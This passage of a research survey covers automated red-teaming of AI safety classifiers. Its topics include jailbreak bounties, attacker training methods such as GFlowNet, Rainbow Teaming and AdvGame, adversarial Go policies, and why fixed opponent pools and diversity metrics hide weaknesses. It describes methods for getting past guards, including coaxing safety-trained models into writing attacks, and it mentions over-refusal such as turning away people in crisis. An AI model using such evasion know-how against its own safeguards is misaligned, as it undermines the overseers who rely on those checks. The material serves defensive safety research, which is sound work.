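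### Government testers with deeper access

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI, tested several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic says they found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release, including universal jailbreaks. It patched some of these, but one universal jailbreak exposed a weakness in the safeguards' design, so Anthropic restructured them instead of blocking only that attack.

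The testers had far more to work with than participants in a public bounty:

- prototypes of safeguards before release
- versions of the model from completely unprotected to fully guarded
- internal documents on the design, known weaknesses and the exact content policy
- the classifiers' scores in real time

The range of versions lets testers build an attack in stages, first getting it to work on an unprotected model and then adapting it to each added layer of defence. This gives them partial successes to build on before any attack beats the full system. They can also compare a disguised attack's answer with the unprotected model's complete harmful answer to see how much the disguise has damaged it.

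The testers' expertise in national security probably helped, but their access may have mattered just as much. Anthropic didn't publish the hours they spent or a comparison with equally skilled people who had only public access. It says that repeated testing over a long period let outside teams find more complex weaknesses than single evaluations would. It also says it was in daily contact with the teams at critical times. In its view, public bounties bring in many varied reports, while expert teams find subtler problems that require deep technical knowledge.

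### Time and money

An obvious objection to human testers is that they are slow, expensive and few. Anthropic's standing bounty pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, which comes to at most $520 an hour for 50 hours of skilled work. Few people have the necessary skill. Of the 13,960 users who tried the public challenge, four passed every level.

Automated attackers now do better than people on some of the same tasks. 智东西 reported that Anvil beat the best human jailbreaks in 23 of 24 biology comparisons, and GPT-Red did better than human attackers on a set of prompt-injection scenarios. Automated attackers can also run overnight, which suits developers who change a classifier every few weeks and can't run a two-month bounty on each version.

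Human testers can still be useful if they supply a few attacks and language models write variations on them. Anthropic tested this with about 16,000 prompts from the prototype's bounty. It split them by date, had language models write variations on the earlier half, and trained a classifier on the results, which took 30 to 40 minutes. Attack success on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on one set of harmless biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

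This result weakens the argument that human testers are valuable mainly for their originality. If training on variations of the earlier attacks stopped nearly all of the later ones, the later ones were probably not very new. Most participants seem to have reworked a limited stock of ideas, which is what critics say about automated attackers. The remaining 0.53% may include the unusual attacks that justify paying people, or may just be better versions of familiar ones.

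### New attacks and new goals

Nearly all comparisons between human and automated attackers fix the goal in advance. Both sides get the same questions or tasks, and the winner is whichever gets better answers or gets them sooner. Automated attackers have recently done better on that measure. A developer also needs to know whether its tools never try some kinds of attack, and whether it has chosen the right goals to test.

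Only people used 18 of the classes of strategy tried against Anthropic's biology classifiers, which suggests that human testers still contribute kinds of attack that automated attackers don't. But once a developer gives those strategies to an automated attacker, people keep their advantage only if they invent more.

Choosing goals is harder to automate, because an automated attacker is rewarded for reaching goals that someone has already chosen. Anthropic consulted outside specialists before deciding which weapons threats to focus on, and it acknowledges that its protection is weaker against approaches to these weapons that it did not focus on. An attacker given a list of questions could get past the classifier on every one without revealing a dangerous question missing from the list.

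Automated tests can miss some failures. Anthropic, quoted by Ryan, gives the example of a model that refuses every conversation about suicide. It would do well on a test that counts refusals, and an attacker rewarded for harmful answers would record each refusal as a failed attempt. Someone has to know that turning away a person in crisis is harmful before anyone can design a test for it. A language model could suggest such harms, and a capable one might suggest many, but specialists would still have to judge which ones matter.

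The bounties are poor evidence that people are good at noticing new kinds of failure, because Anthropic didn't ask participants to look for them. It supplied the questions and paid for each report according to how many of them the attack got the system to answer. For the later systems, it increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut them for attacks that worked on fewer questions. This makes sense for finding the most dangerous attacks on a known list of questions, but it gives a participant who notices a different kind of failure little reason to spend time on it.

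## Whether a fixed opponent pool hides failures

A bounty that pays for answers to a list of questions gives testers little reason to look for failures outside the list. Fixed opponents can limit an automated search in a similar way. Researchers use the word "fixed" for several different arrangements, though, and each one hides different failures:

| What stays fixed | What it can hide |
|---|---|
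| The target that attackers train on | Weaknesses that an attacker has no reason to look for once one attack works |
| The attackers that a defender trains on | Weaknesses that none of those attackers uses |
| The attacks in the final test | Newer attacks, and attacks that someone would adapt to this particular defender |

Freezing the target is often the right choice. A developer about to release a classifier wants to know how that version fails, and an attacker can specialise in it only if it stays the same for a while. The drawback is mode collapse, though OpenAI's nine-defender test suggested that training against several different targets can reduce it.

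Freezing the attackers is harder to justify, because a classifier soon learns all it can from them. In the code-review experiments by Pahwa and colleagues, freezing the attacker removed most of the benefit of training.

A fixed set of attacks lets a developer compare versions of a classifier. If the attacks changed every month, the developer couldn't tell whether the classifier had improved or the attacks had become weaker. But the score measures performance only on those attacks, and it is even less informative if the developer has trained the classifier on similar ones.

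### Attacking superhuman Go programs

The clearest test outside safety classification comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. KataGo had trained mainly against itself, so its opponent pool consisted of its own versions. The researchers froze KataGo and trained a new agent solely to beat it. The agent won more than 97% of games at settings where KataGo is superhuman.

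The agent won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo rather than by playing Go well. Its main strategy was to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save. Human experts could learn the strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help, and it also worked against other leading Go programs. Training had presumably never fixed the weakness because none of KataGo's opponents exploited it.

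Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. For each one, they froze the defended program and trained a new attacker against it:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-built positions that show the known attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training an attacker and retraining the program against it | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

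Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, so a test with only those attacks would have suggested that the problem was solved. But most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring strategy, which means the programs had learned to stop particular versions of it rather than the strategy as a whole.

The result for repeated rounds matters most here because that defence is close to what supporters of attacker populations recommend for classifiers. The defence failed even though Go has exact rules, a reliable way to decide who won, an extremely strong defender and far fewer possible moves than there are possible prompts.

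The Go win rates don't carry over to classifiers. The Go attackers could consult the target's neural network when choosing moves, which outsiders usually can't do with a deployed classifier. An operator can also make a classifier stricter and accept more over-refusal, but a Go program can't decline a difficult game. The testing method does carry over. A defender's record against the attackers it trained with is weak evidence of how it would do against a new one, so the developer has to freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it.

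### Changing the target so that the attacker moves on

Repairing the target during the search can keep an attacker from repeating itself. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) did this with four small language models that had no separate classifiers. The attacker was another small language model, and the judge was the safety classifier Llama Guard 2.

The attacker trained with a method called GFlowNet, which tries to sample many good prompts instead of finding the single best one. The target distribution is

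P(prompt) ∝ P_start(prompt) × exp(harm score ÷ β)

P_start is the probability that the starting model would write the prompt, the harm score is the judge's average confidence that the answer is harmful, and β controls how strongly the attacker favours high scores.

This method still favours weaknesses that are easy to find. Suppose 10% of the starting model's prompts exploit weakness A and 0.01% exploit weakness B. If both have a harm score of 0.9, the attacker will still use A 1,000 times as often as B. Now suppose the researchers retrain the target until A's harm score is zero. With β at 0.1, B's weight is multiplied by e^9, or about 8,100, while A's stays at its starting value, so the attacker will use B about eight times as often as A.

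Active Attacks applies this idea in rounds:

1. Train the attacker against the current target and save every prompt that the judge scores as harmful.
2. Have the target write refusals to the saved prompts, and train it on them.
3. Reset the attacker to its starting model, clear its memory of past attempts and return to step 1.
4. After the last round, train a final attacker on the prompts from all rounds.

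The resets work like those of AlphaStar's exploiters. In the main experiments, variety stopped increasing after about five rounds. Retraining the target added only 1 hour and 18 minutes to a run of about 22.5 hours.

Yun and colleagues compared this with other ways of training an attacker, giving each the same number of queries to the judge. They retrained a fresh copy of each target on 1,024 prompts from one attacker, then tested it against all the attackers. The table gives the share of attacks that the targets resisted, averaged over the four models:

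| Target retrained on attacks from | Plain reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 7.9% | 18.5% | 3.5% | 11.3% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 100.0% | 83.0% | 62.9% | 45.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 86.6% | 100.0% | 60.8% | 51.5% |
| GFlowNet | 93.4% | 83.6% | 97.9% | 71.9% |
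| Active Attacks | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

Each of the four retrained targets resisted at least 97.9% of attacks from the attacker that supplied its training prompts. But one of them resisted less than half of the attacks from Active Attacks, and a developer who tested each target only against the attacker that supplied its training prompts would have missed this weakness.

The paper's headline improvement in cross-attack success, from 0.07% to 31.28%, compares two different attackers on two different targets. On one of the four models, GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against the target retrained with Active Attacks, and Active Attacks' prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against the target retrained with GFlowNet. The averages across all four models are 0.2% and 28.1%. Active Attacks clearly does better, but the ratio of more than 400 that Yun and colleagues emphasise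 depends mostly on how close the smaller rate is to zero.

Later attacks on a retrained target could exploit weaknesses in the original model or ones that the retraining introduced. The table's first row suggests that they mostly exploit original weaknesses, because the original models resisted only 11.3% of the final attacker's prompts.

It is less clear how many of the original model's weaknesses the search found. Active Attacks found harmful answers in six of the judge's 11 hazard categories, while the published examples from each earlier method fell into a single category. One Active Attacks example is a question about how doctors treat tetanus, which the judge counted as a request for specialised advice. The judge stayed the same throughout, so repairing the target's real weaknesses may have pushed the attacker towards the judge's mistakes.

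Training a model to refuse such questions would also increase over-refusal. Yun and colleagues checked that the retrained model kept its general abilities on six benchmarks, but they didn't report testing it on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A model that refused everything would do as well in the table as the model in the last row. They also didn't train a new attacker against the final model, so its 99.6% is comparable to a retrained Go program's record against the attacks it was retrained on.

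### Training both sides together

Other researchers let the attacker and defender change continuously, as Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) did for a safety classifier in *DuoGuard*. One model generates training examples in several languages, and a classifier learns to label them. The training steers the generator towards examples the classifier gets wrong. The classifier has half a billion parameters, but it scored nearly 10% higher than the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on English benchmarks and ran 4.5 times as fast.

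DuoGuard targeted a classifier alone, so it is more relevant to guards than most of this research. However, its benchmarks are fixed sets of labelled text. The results show that a changing generator can produce useful training data, but they don't show that the classifier would resist someone trying to get past it.

*Chasing Moving Targets* describes Self-RedTeam, a method that trains a language model to answer safely without a separate classifier. One model plays both attacker and defender. The paper reports that attackers trained against a changing defender wrote prompts that were about a fifth more varied than those from attackers trained against a fixed defender.

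*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues against using one model as both attacker and defender, because a model that learns to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write attacks. Its method, AdvGame, uses two separate models. The attacker rewrites a request without changing its intent, trying to get an answer if the request is harmful and a refusal if it is harmless. AdvGame therefore searches for over-refusal with an adapting opponent, which the attackers of Pahwa and colleagues did not do.

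The researchers tested the resulting defenders with saved jailbreaks and with attacks that adapted to each model. These are the attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, which had no separate classifier:

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, saved jailbreaks | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak, saved jailbreaks | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| PAIR, which adapts readable prompts | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
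| TAP, which adapts readable prompts | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| AdvGame's own attacker, ten tries | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG, which searches for unreadable strings | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

AdvGame's gains extended to PAIR and TAP, which were not used in training. The defender resisted them about as well as it resisted the attacker it trained against, but GCG succeeded more than twice as often as that attacker. AdvGame's attacker stays close to ordinary language, so the defender never trained against strings like GCG's. The researchers say they left such attacks out deliberately and that other filters can catch them.

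A failure on Llama 3.1 8B is harder to excuse, because it involved readable prompts. On a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online, AdvGame reduced attack success only from 49.3% to 42.0%. Three other defences, applied to a closely related model, reduced it to 1% or less. Existing methods could therefore have largely fixed the weakness, but AdvGame's attacker apparently didn't explore it enough.

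Llama also began to refuse many more harmless requests written like jailbreaks. The share it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while Qwen's fell from 100% to 94.4%. The researchers attribute the difference to the weaker attacker in the Llama runs, which covered fewer of the harmless prompts that provoke refusals. Even an opponent that keeps adapting can give the defender too little practice with a whole class of request.

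The AdvGame experiments also help show how much the changing attacker contributes. Stopping the attacker from improving raised attack success on Qwen from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak. Replacing the judge had a larger effect in this setting. The normal judge compares two answers and picks the better one. With a judge that scored each answer separately, the rates were 14.1% and 30.8%.

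### Equilibrium and coverage

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* that bringing both agents to an equilibrium should make training more comprehensive and improve coverage of prompts, because neither agent can then gain by switching strategy.

Their own analysis gives a reason to doubt it. Without a reward for variety, the attacker converges on the single prompt that gets the least safe answers. This maximizes its average score, since using its second-best prompt even occasionally would lower it. But a developer who reviewed the attacker's prompts would learn about only one weakness.

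Zheng and colleagues show that adding a reward for randomness prevents this. Against a given defender, the best strategy for the attacker is then

P(prompt) ∝ exp(−safety score ÷ η)

where η sets the size of the reward. Suppose that one prompt gets a safe answer 10% of the time and another gets one 50% of the time. With η at 0.1, the attacker uses the first about 55 times as often as the second. The second weakness still gets almost 2% of the attempts, compared with none if the attacker cares only about success. The variety comes from the added reward, and an equilibrium without it would be just as stable.

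Their experiments also suggest this. They trained language models without separate classifiers and tested them on fixed sets of harmful prompts. On one set, attacks succeeded 10.9% of the time after standard training on fixed prompts, 9.3% after training against an adapting attacker, and 4.5% when that attacker was also rewarded for variety. Results on two other sets followed the same pattern. Most of the improvement over standard training came from the variety reward.

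A true equilibrium would still be valuable for the defender because it also protects against prompts the attacker never sends, but it is hard to reach. If the attacker sends only one prompt, the defender trains on only that prompt, and its behaviour on others depends on how well the training generalises.

The guaranteed convergence is also slow. Zheng and colleagues prove that the distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds. The algorithm as written finds the best update in every round, but in the experiments the defender trained for only 200 steps at a time and the attacker for 400. An equilibrium result therefore can't show that a real training run has covered a classifier's weaknesses.

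### Why old attackers still matter

An adapting opponent can also cause forgetting. A guard that trains only against the latest attacker may lose its defence against an earlier one, much as AlphaStar's agents did in pure self-play. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examined this using attacks on an AI agent protected by a guard that screens its actions before they take effect.

FORK's guard is a language model with fixed weights. It learns by revising a library of written rules about what to block and how to explain a refusal. The attacker reads every refusal and revises a library of its own. The two take turns revising, which produces attackers A1, A3, A5 and A7 and guards D2, D4, D6 and D8. FORK saves every version and chooses opponents by solving the payoff matrix, much as PSRO does.

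They then ran every attacker against every guard on the 65 training scenarios, with up to five attempts at each harmful goal:

| Guard | Average attack success | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|
| D0, with no learned rules | 51.0% | A5 |
| D2 | 36.5% | A5 |
| D4 | 32.7% | A5 |
| D6 | Between 32.7% and 37.5% | A3 |
| D8 | Between 32.7% and 37.5% | A7 |

The guard improved quickly for two rounds and then stopped, while the attackers kept making small gains. A5 succeeded against D4 in 35.9% of scenarios, up from 31.2% for A3, and A7 succeeded against D6 in 39.1%, up from 37.5% for A5. One scenario is worth about 1.5 percentage points, so the first gain is roughly three scenarios and the second is roughly one.

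The latest attacker, A7, was the strongest against only the latest guard, so a developer who kept only A7 would have underestimated how often the other four guards fail. Results from the saved attackers also led the researchers to deploy D4, which had the lowest average and worst-case failure rates, instead of D8, which had trained the longest.

A3's results suggest that some forgetting did occur. A3 succeeded against D4 in 31.2% of scenarios. It was the strongest attacker against D6, so its success rate there was at least A7's 39.1%. D6 therefore did worse than the earlier guard, D4, against an attacker that already existed when both trained. The difference is about five scenarios from a single training run, so it could partly be chance.

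A separate experiment used 474 new scenarios and an attacker based on a language model that had played no part in training. It compared guards that had trained against different opponents:

| Opponents during training | Attack success on new scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 39.3% |
| The initial attacker, which never changed | 35.8% |
| The latest attacker only | 36.2% |
| A mixture of all saved attackers | 31.1% |

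Training against only the latest attacker was no better than training against one that never changed. Both lowered attack success by three to four points compared with no training, while training against the mixture of saved attackers lowered it by about eight. But each row comes from a single training run, and the five-point gap between the last two rows is a little under two standard errors if the scenarios are independent. The result fits the theory, but other teams should repeat it before relying on the size of the effect.

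The mixture also wasn't needed just to keep attack success low. A guard with no learned rules that gave the same uninformative refusal every time held attack success to 30.3%. But under attack, the agent completed only 58.6% of harmless tasks with this guard, compared with 68.4% with the fully trained one. Training against the pool let the guard explain its refusals without giving attackers much help.

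Man and colleagues also show that a frozen test can make vulnerable agents look almost invulnerable. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of saved attacks, two leading AI agents with no guard failed at most 0.2% of the time. On FORK-World, much of which reuses AgentDojo's scenarios, an adapting attacker succeeded against the same agents in 66.3% and 73.9% of cases. That attacker also had five attempts instead of one and could alter the user's messages, so adaptation explains only part of the difference.

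### Opponents from different teams

In most of these experiments, one team built both the attackers and the defenders, often from the same few models. The opponents may therefore share assumptions that the pool never tests. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) presents software for testing separately developed attackers and defenders against each other. Each side connects through a simple web interface and doesn't have to reveal its code or weights.

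The defender protects a chatbot that holds invented secrets, so the judge can check whether a leak is real. When the defender blocks an attack, the chatbot still writes an answer for the judge to score, but the attacker doesn't receive it. This shows whether the attack would have worked without the defence.

Shen and colleagues ran one attacker against two kinds of defence, each with a large and a small model behind it. The first defence checks both requests and answers in three stages, and the second asks a model one yes-or-no question about each request. The targets were guarded systems, with a different chatbot model in each column:

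| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages, large model | 0% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Three stages, small model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One question, large model | 4.4% | 0% | 63.3% |
| One question, small model | 13.3% | 0% | 70.0% |

The weakest defence looked perfect when it guarded Gemini 2.5 Pro but failed 70% of the time when it guarded Ministral 3B. In another run, the chatbot refused all 30 attacks, so a minimal defence appeared to stop them even though it blocked none. The protected model is therefore another thing that a developer may have held fixed without thinking about it. A classifier that has only guarded a cautious model could have serious weaknesses that appear when it guards a different one.

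The experiment also shows that a single search can be unreliable. Three runs of the same attacker against the weakest defence with GPT-4o had success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. If each attempt had an independent 13.3% chance of success, the average across the three runs, all 30 attempts would fail in only about one run in 70. The attacker learned from its earlier attempts within each run, so early failures may have led to later ones. A pool with one attacker from one training run could miss a weakness for the same reason.

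These results provide little evidence so far about how independently built attackers and defences perform against each other. The attacker and both defences in the table came with the platform. Shen and colleagues ran independently published tools only twice, once for six rounds and once for 26, and they leave a systematic study to future work. They also inferred from server logs which model each chatbot had used, with less certainty for Gemini than for the other two.

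### Whether adaptation removes the blind spot

An adapting pool shifts the blind spot more than it removes it, but it can still help. Active Attacks found kinds of harmful answer that earlier attackers missed, and AdvGame's defender became much harder to beat with methods it had never encountered. However, new attackers still beat the retrained Go programs in most games, usually with variations on the strategy that the training was meant to eliminate.

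The remaining failures tend to depend on what training held constant. AdvGame's attacker wrote ordinary language, and its defender stayed vulnerable to unreadable strings. Active Attacks kept the same judge, and one of the six categories it reported is based at least partly on a question most people would consider harmless. Adding more attackers of the same kind would probably not have fixed either problem.

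A developer should therefore keep old attackers in the pool, then test the finished classifier against opponents that were not used to train it. AdvGame's tests with PAIR, TAP and GCG come close to this, as do Anvil's attacks on Anthropic's production classifiers. A stricter test, used in Go, is to freeze the finished guard and train a new attacker against it, preferably from a different starting model and with a different judge. None of the guards trained against an adapting opponent in these experiments has been tested this way, so new attackers may defeat them despite their low attack success rates, as happened with the retrained Go programs.

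## What the attackers can reach

A new attacker trained against a frozen guard can find only the weaknesses its setup lets it reach. Its developers choose its goals, which part of the input it may change, how many turns and queries it gets, what feedback it receives, and which languages and media it works in. The model it starts from determines its first attacks and may refuse some of the work. Adding copies of the attacker relaxes only the query limit. For example, attackers that each send a single message will miss a weakness that appears only in a second message, however many of them there are.

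Developers often leave an attacker's goals implicit. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) point out that most automated attackers get their reward from a content-safety classifier. Even if the classifier recognises many kinds of harm, an attacker that can get the full reward with profanity may never produce anything else. The reward also doesn't encourage it to look for harms that such classifiers rarely cover, such as leaking a user's private data through a link.

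The other limits can hide failures just as completely. GPT-Red's attacker typically writes the text that one tool returns, so it would miss an attack that needs changes in two places. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4 refused a range of harmful requests in English but engaged with them in a less widely used language. An attacker limited to English would have missed that failure.

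### Attackers that refuse

A safety-trained model may decline to write attacks, so Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) started from a model without safety training in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. Anthropic found that Anvil could do almost nothing with its attacker's safeguards on.

Padmakumar and colleagues, at NVIDIA, deliberately chose a small safety-trained model, Qwen3-8B, to train as an attacker. Their instructions described the task as helping a security engineer, and they deducted 0.2 points for any output without a usable attack, which would include a refusal. The attacker's success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goals it trained on, so safety training doesn't rule a model out as an attacker.

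An attacker's average success rate can hide its refusals to pursue particular goals. Attackers built on safety-trained models probably refuse most often on the most dangerous subjects, which are the ones a developer most wants to test. When an attacker scores zero on one of these, the developer needs to check whether the target resisted or the attacker never tried.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

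An attacker tends to settle on a few of the attacks it can reach. Zheng and colleagues showed that an attacker rewarded only for success does best by always using its most successful prompt.

Suppose attack A works 90% of the time and an unexplored attack B would work 20% of the time. An attacker would average 9 successes in ten attempts using only A, and 8.3 if it used B for one of them. The developer would learn a good deal from a first success with B and almost nothing from another success with A, but both earn the same reward. This reward therefore encourages mode collapse, and better training may only make it happen sooner.

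In theory, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model should help keep attacks varied, because it leaves every working prompt some share of the attempts. In practice, ordinary reinforcement learning trains on the prompts the attacker currently writes, so an attack the attacker has almost stopped using has little chance to recover. A heavier penalty keeps more variety but holds the attacker closer to ordinary, ineffective prompts. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that getting both success and variety was hard even with an added bonus for novelty.

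### Rewarding an attacker for doing something different

Beutel and colleagues, at OpenAI, changed both the goals and the reward. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model writes a long list of goals, each with a test for whether an answer meets it. It can also derive them from a collection of earlier attacks by people.
2. The attacker receives one goal and an example attack, which usually doesn't work.
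3. It writes a first attack and earns more if the attack succeeds and stays fairly close to the example. Because the examples vary, this keeps the attacks for different goals apart.
4. It then writes further attacks on the same goal, and each earns more if it differs from the earlier ones.

The reward for difference is

difference = 1 − highest similarity to any earlier attack in the sequence

The researchers measured similarity between embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In one version, they first removed the part of the embedding that reflects the goal, so the attacker had to vary its style or tactics. They multiplied the parts of the reward together, so a novel attack that failed earned very little.

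The target was GPT-4 Turbo without a separate classifier, and OpenAI's moderation classifier judged its answers. The table compares attackers over ten attempts at each goal:

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given an example attack | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
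| Generated goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, reward for any difference | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Generated goals, reward for difference in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Plain reinforcement learning produced almost nothing but repeated attacks. The full method's success rate was 17 points lower, but its attacks were much more varied, which makes it a good choice for a developer who wants to survey weaknesses.

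The attacker mostly ignored its assigned goals. With either diversity reward, only 3% of its attacks got an answer that met the goal. Half of the success reward came from the goal's test and half from the moderation classifier, so the attacker could earn half by getting any harmful answer. In a separate prompt-injection experiment, the goal's test was the only measure of success, and this problem did not appear. Attacks succeeded 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker, and were nearly as diverse as the untrained attacker's. A long list of goals therefore seems to widen a search only when the attacker has to meet them to earn its reward.

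Attackers can also exploit the reward for difference. Beutel and colleagues found that attackers could easily look different by adding irrelevant text, so they penalised length. Attacks from the novelty-bonus method looked fairly uniform to a human reader even though they scored well above those from plain reinforcement learning. The method also compares an attack only with earlier attempts in the same sequence, so an attacker could reuse one set of tricks on every goal without losing any of this reward.

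### An archive with one place for each type

An archive removes the benefit of repetition by storing only one attack of each type. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid with ten categories of risk along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, and the search fills them in this way:

1. Pick a prompt from the archive and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
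2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt for the new cell's category, then for its style.
3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Send it to the target, and have a judge compare the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt gets.
5. Keep whichever prompt gets the more harmful answer, and return to step 1.

The attackers are not trained, so the variety in their prompts comes from the grid. A prompt that works in one cell can serve as a starting point for another. The search did worse without this sharing, whether it started each prompt from scratch or rewrote prompts only within their own cells. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archives for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B succeeded. Neither target had a separate classifier.

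A full grid can still contain a lot of repetition. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed step 3, success rose to 99%, but the search reused effective prompts across many cells, and a measure of overlapping wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79. One general weakness could then fill much of the grid and be mistaken for many separate findings.

The system assumes that a rewritten prompt belongs in the cell it was meant for, which also needs checking. In one of the evaluations, the safety classifier Llama Guard counted an attack as successful only if the answer violated the assigned risk category. It did not check whether the prompt used the assigned style.

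Each cell also holds only one example of what may be a large group of weaknesses. After Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts from 12 archives, the success rate of prompts from three other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. A new search against the retrained model still reached a success rate of 39%. Many of the types in the grid evidently contained successful attacks that were missing from the earlier archives or that the retraining had introduced.

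### Sampling in proportion to reward

GFlowNets, the method behind Active Attacks, aim to write each prompt in proportion to its reward. Lee and colleagues trained attackers this way with the loss

loss = (log(Z × P(x) ÷ R(x)))²

Here P(x) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, R(x) is the reward for that prompt, and Z is an estimate of the total reward of all possible prompts. When the loss is zero for every prompt, P(x) equals R(x) ÷ Z.

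The reward combines how harmful the answer is with how natural the prompt is, measured by its log-likelihood under a language model. Lee and colleagues give examples of prompts with nearly identical harm scores but log-likelihoods of about −26 and −83. If the reward uses likelihood at full weight, the attacker should write the first more than 10^24 times as often as the second, although both are grammatical and got harmful answers. Too little weight on likelihood, however, encourages strange text that exploits errors in the judge.

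To reduce this sensitivity, Lee and colleagues saved every prompt that passed a minimum score for both harm and naturalness, then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on them. All the saved prompts counted equally, so the large differences in reward no longer mattered. This step took less than 5% of the training time.

Sampling in proportion to reward does not guarantee variety when rewards are rare. *HarmAug* (2024) reports that an attacker trained this way collapsed because a safety-tuned target refused most of its prompts. Retraining on the successful prompts was again the remedy, but it can't recover a kind of attack that never succeeded during the search. The problem is probably worse when a classifier guards the target, since an attack then has to get past both.

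Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, say that GFlowNets are notorious for unstable training and mode collapse, and that unreliable rewards in red-teaming accelerate the collapse. Their version removes the need to estimate Z by comparing two prompts at a time:

P(x) ÷ P(y) = R(x) ÷ R(y)

Z cancels out because it is the same for both prompts. The method also ignores some comparisons where the rewards may be mostly noise, and discourages the attacker from settling on gibberish. These changes make the method more reliable, but the attacker still has to try a prompt before it can learn the prompt's reward.

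### What counts as a different attack

These methods disagree about what variety means:

| Method | Two attacks count as different if | Differences it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for difference | Their embeddings are far apart | Different weaknesses behind similar text |
| Archive | They belong in different cells | Two weaknesses in one cell, or any type outside the grid |
| Sampling in proportion to reward | They are different prompts | Whether they exploit the same weakness |

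None of them directly counts weaknesses in the target.

A population adds variety only if something keeps its members from converging on the same attacks. If 80% of training runs end on the same easy weakness and a developer trains ten attackers separately with the same reward, about eight will find that weakness, and there is an 11% chance that all ten will. Different starting models, goals or targets make this duplication less likely. So does the diversity term that Pahwa and colleagues used, though it distinguishes only six families of tactic. A population can also keep an unusual attack in one member after the others have abandoned it. But the developers still have to define "different", so the population has the same blind spots as the definition they choose.

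Even a perfect diversity score can hide a missed category. Suppose a classifier has four kinds of weakness, and an attacker finds one attack for each of the first three. The three attacks are completely unalike, with a similarity of 0 for every pair. A common way to score diversity is

diversity = 1 − average similarity between pairs of successful attacks

which gives a perfect 1. Now the attacker finds the fourth weakness, with an attack whose similarity to one of the others is 0.3. The six pairs have an average similarity of 0.05, so diversity falls to 0.95. The attacker has gone from three-quarters of the weaknesses to all of them, and its score is lower.

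A diversity measure compares attacks only with one another, so it can't show how many of a classifier's weaknesses they cover. Measuring coverage would require a complete list of weaknesses, which nobody has. A developer can approximate that list with known categories of harm and report the result for each one, but the report will omit any harm that isn't on the list.

### Finding kinds of harm not seen before

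Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, tested whether automated methods could find harms outside the known categories. The targets were toxicity classifiers alone, and the data came from CivilComments, a collection of online comments. An attack had to meet two conditions:

- adversarial success, meaning that it fooled the classifier
- dimensional diversity, meaning that it represented a type of harm absent from the earlier examples

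Methods that changed individual words failed to fool the classifiers. Prompting a language model to write new attacks fooled them more often, but the attacks mostly repeated known types of harm. Even the best prompting method fooled the classifiers with a new type of harm only 5% of the time.

That figure reflects the language models and methods of 2024, so it is weak evidence of what a current model could do. The test is still useful because it scores novelty and success together. An attacker could score well on novelty alone by writing harmless text about a new subject, or on success alone by repeating a known attack.

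More recent tests have usually given the attacker the new category. Padmakumar and colleagues trained their attacker on one set of goals and tested it on another, including several that content-safety datasets rarely contain. For each goal, a larger model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise a request, and five yes-or-no questions for judging the target's answer. The attacker combined an example with a disguise and received a reinforcement learning reward when the answer met the goal.

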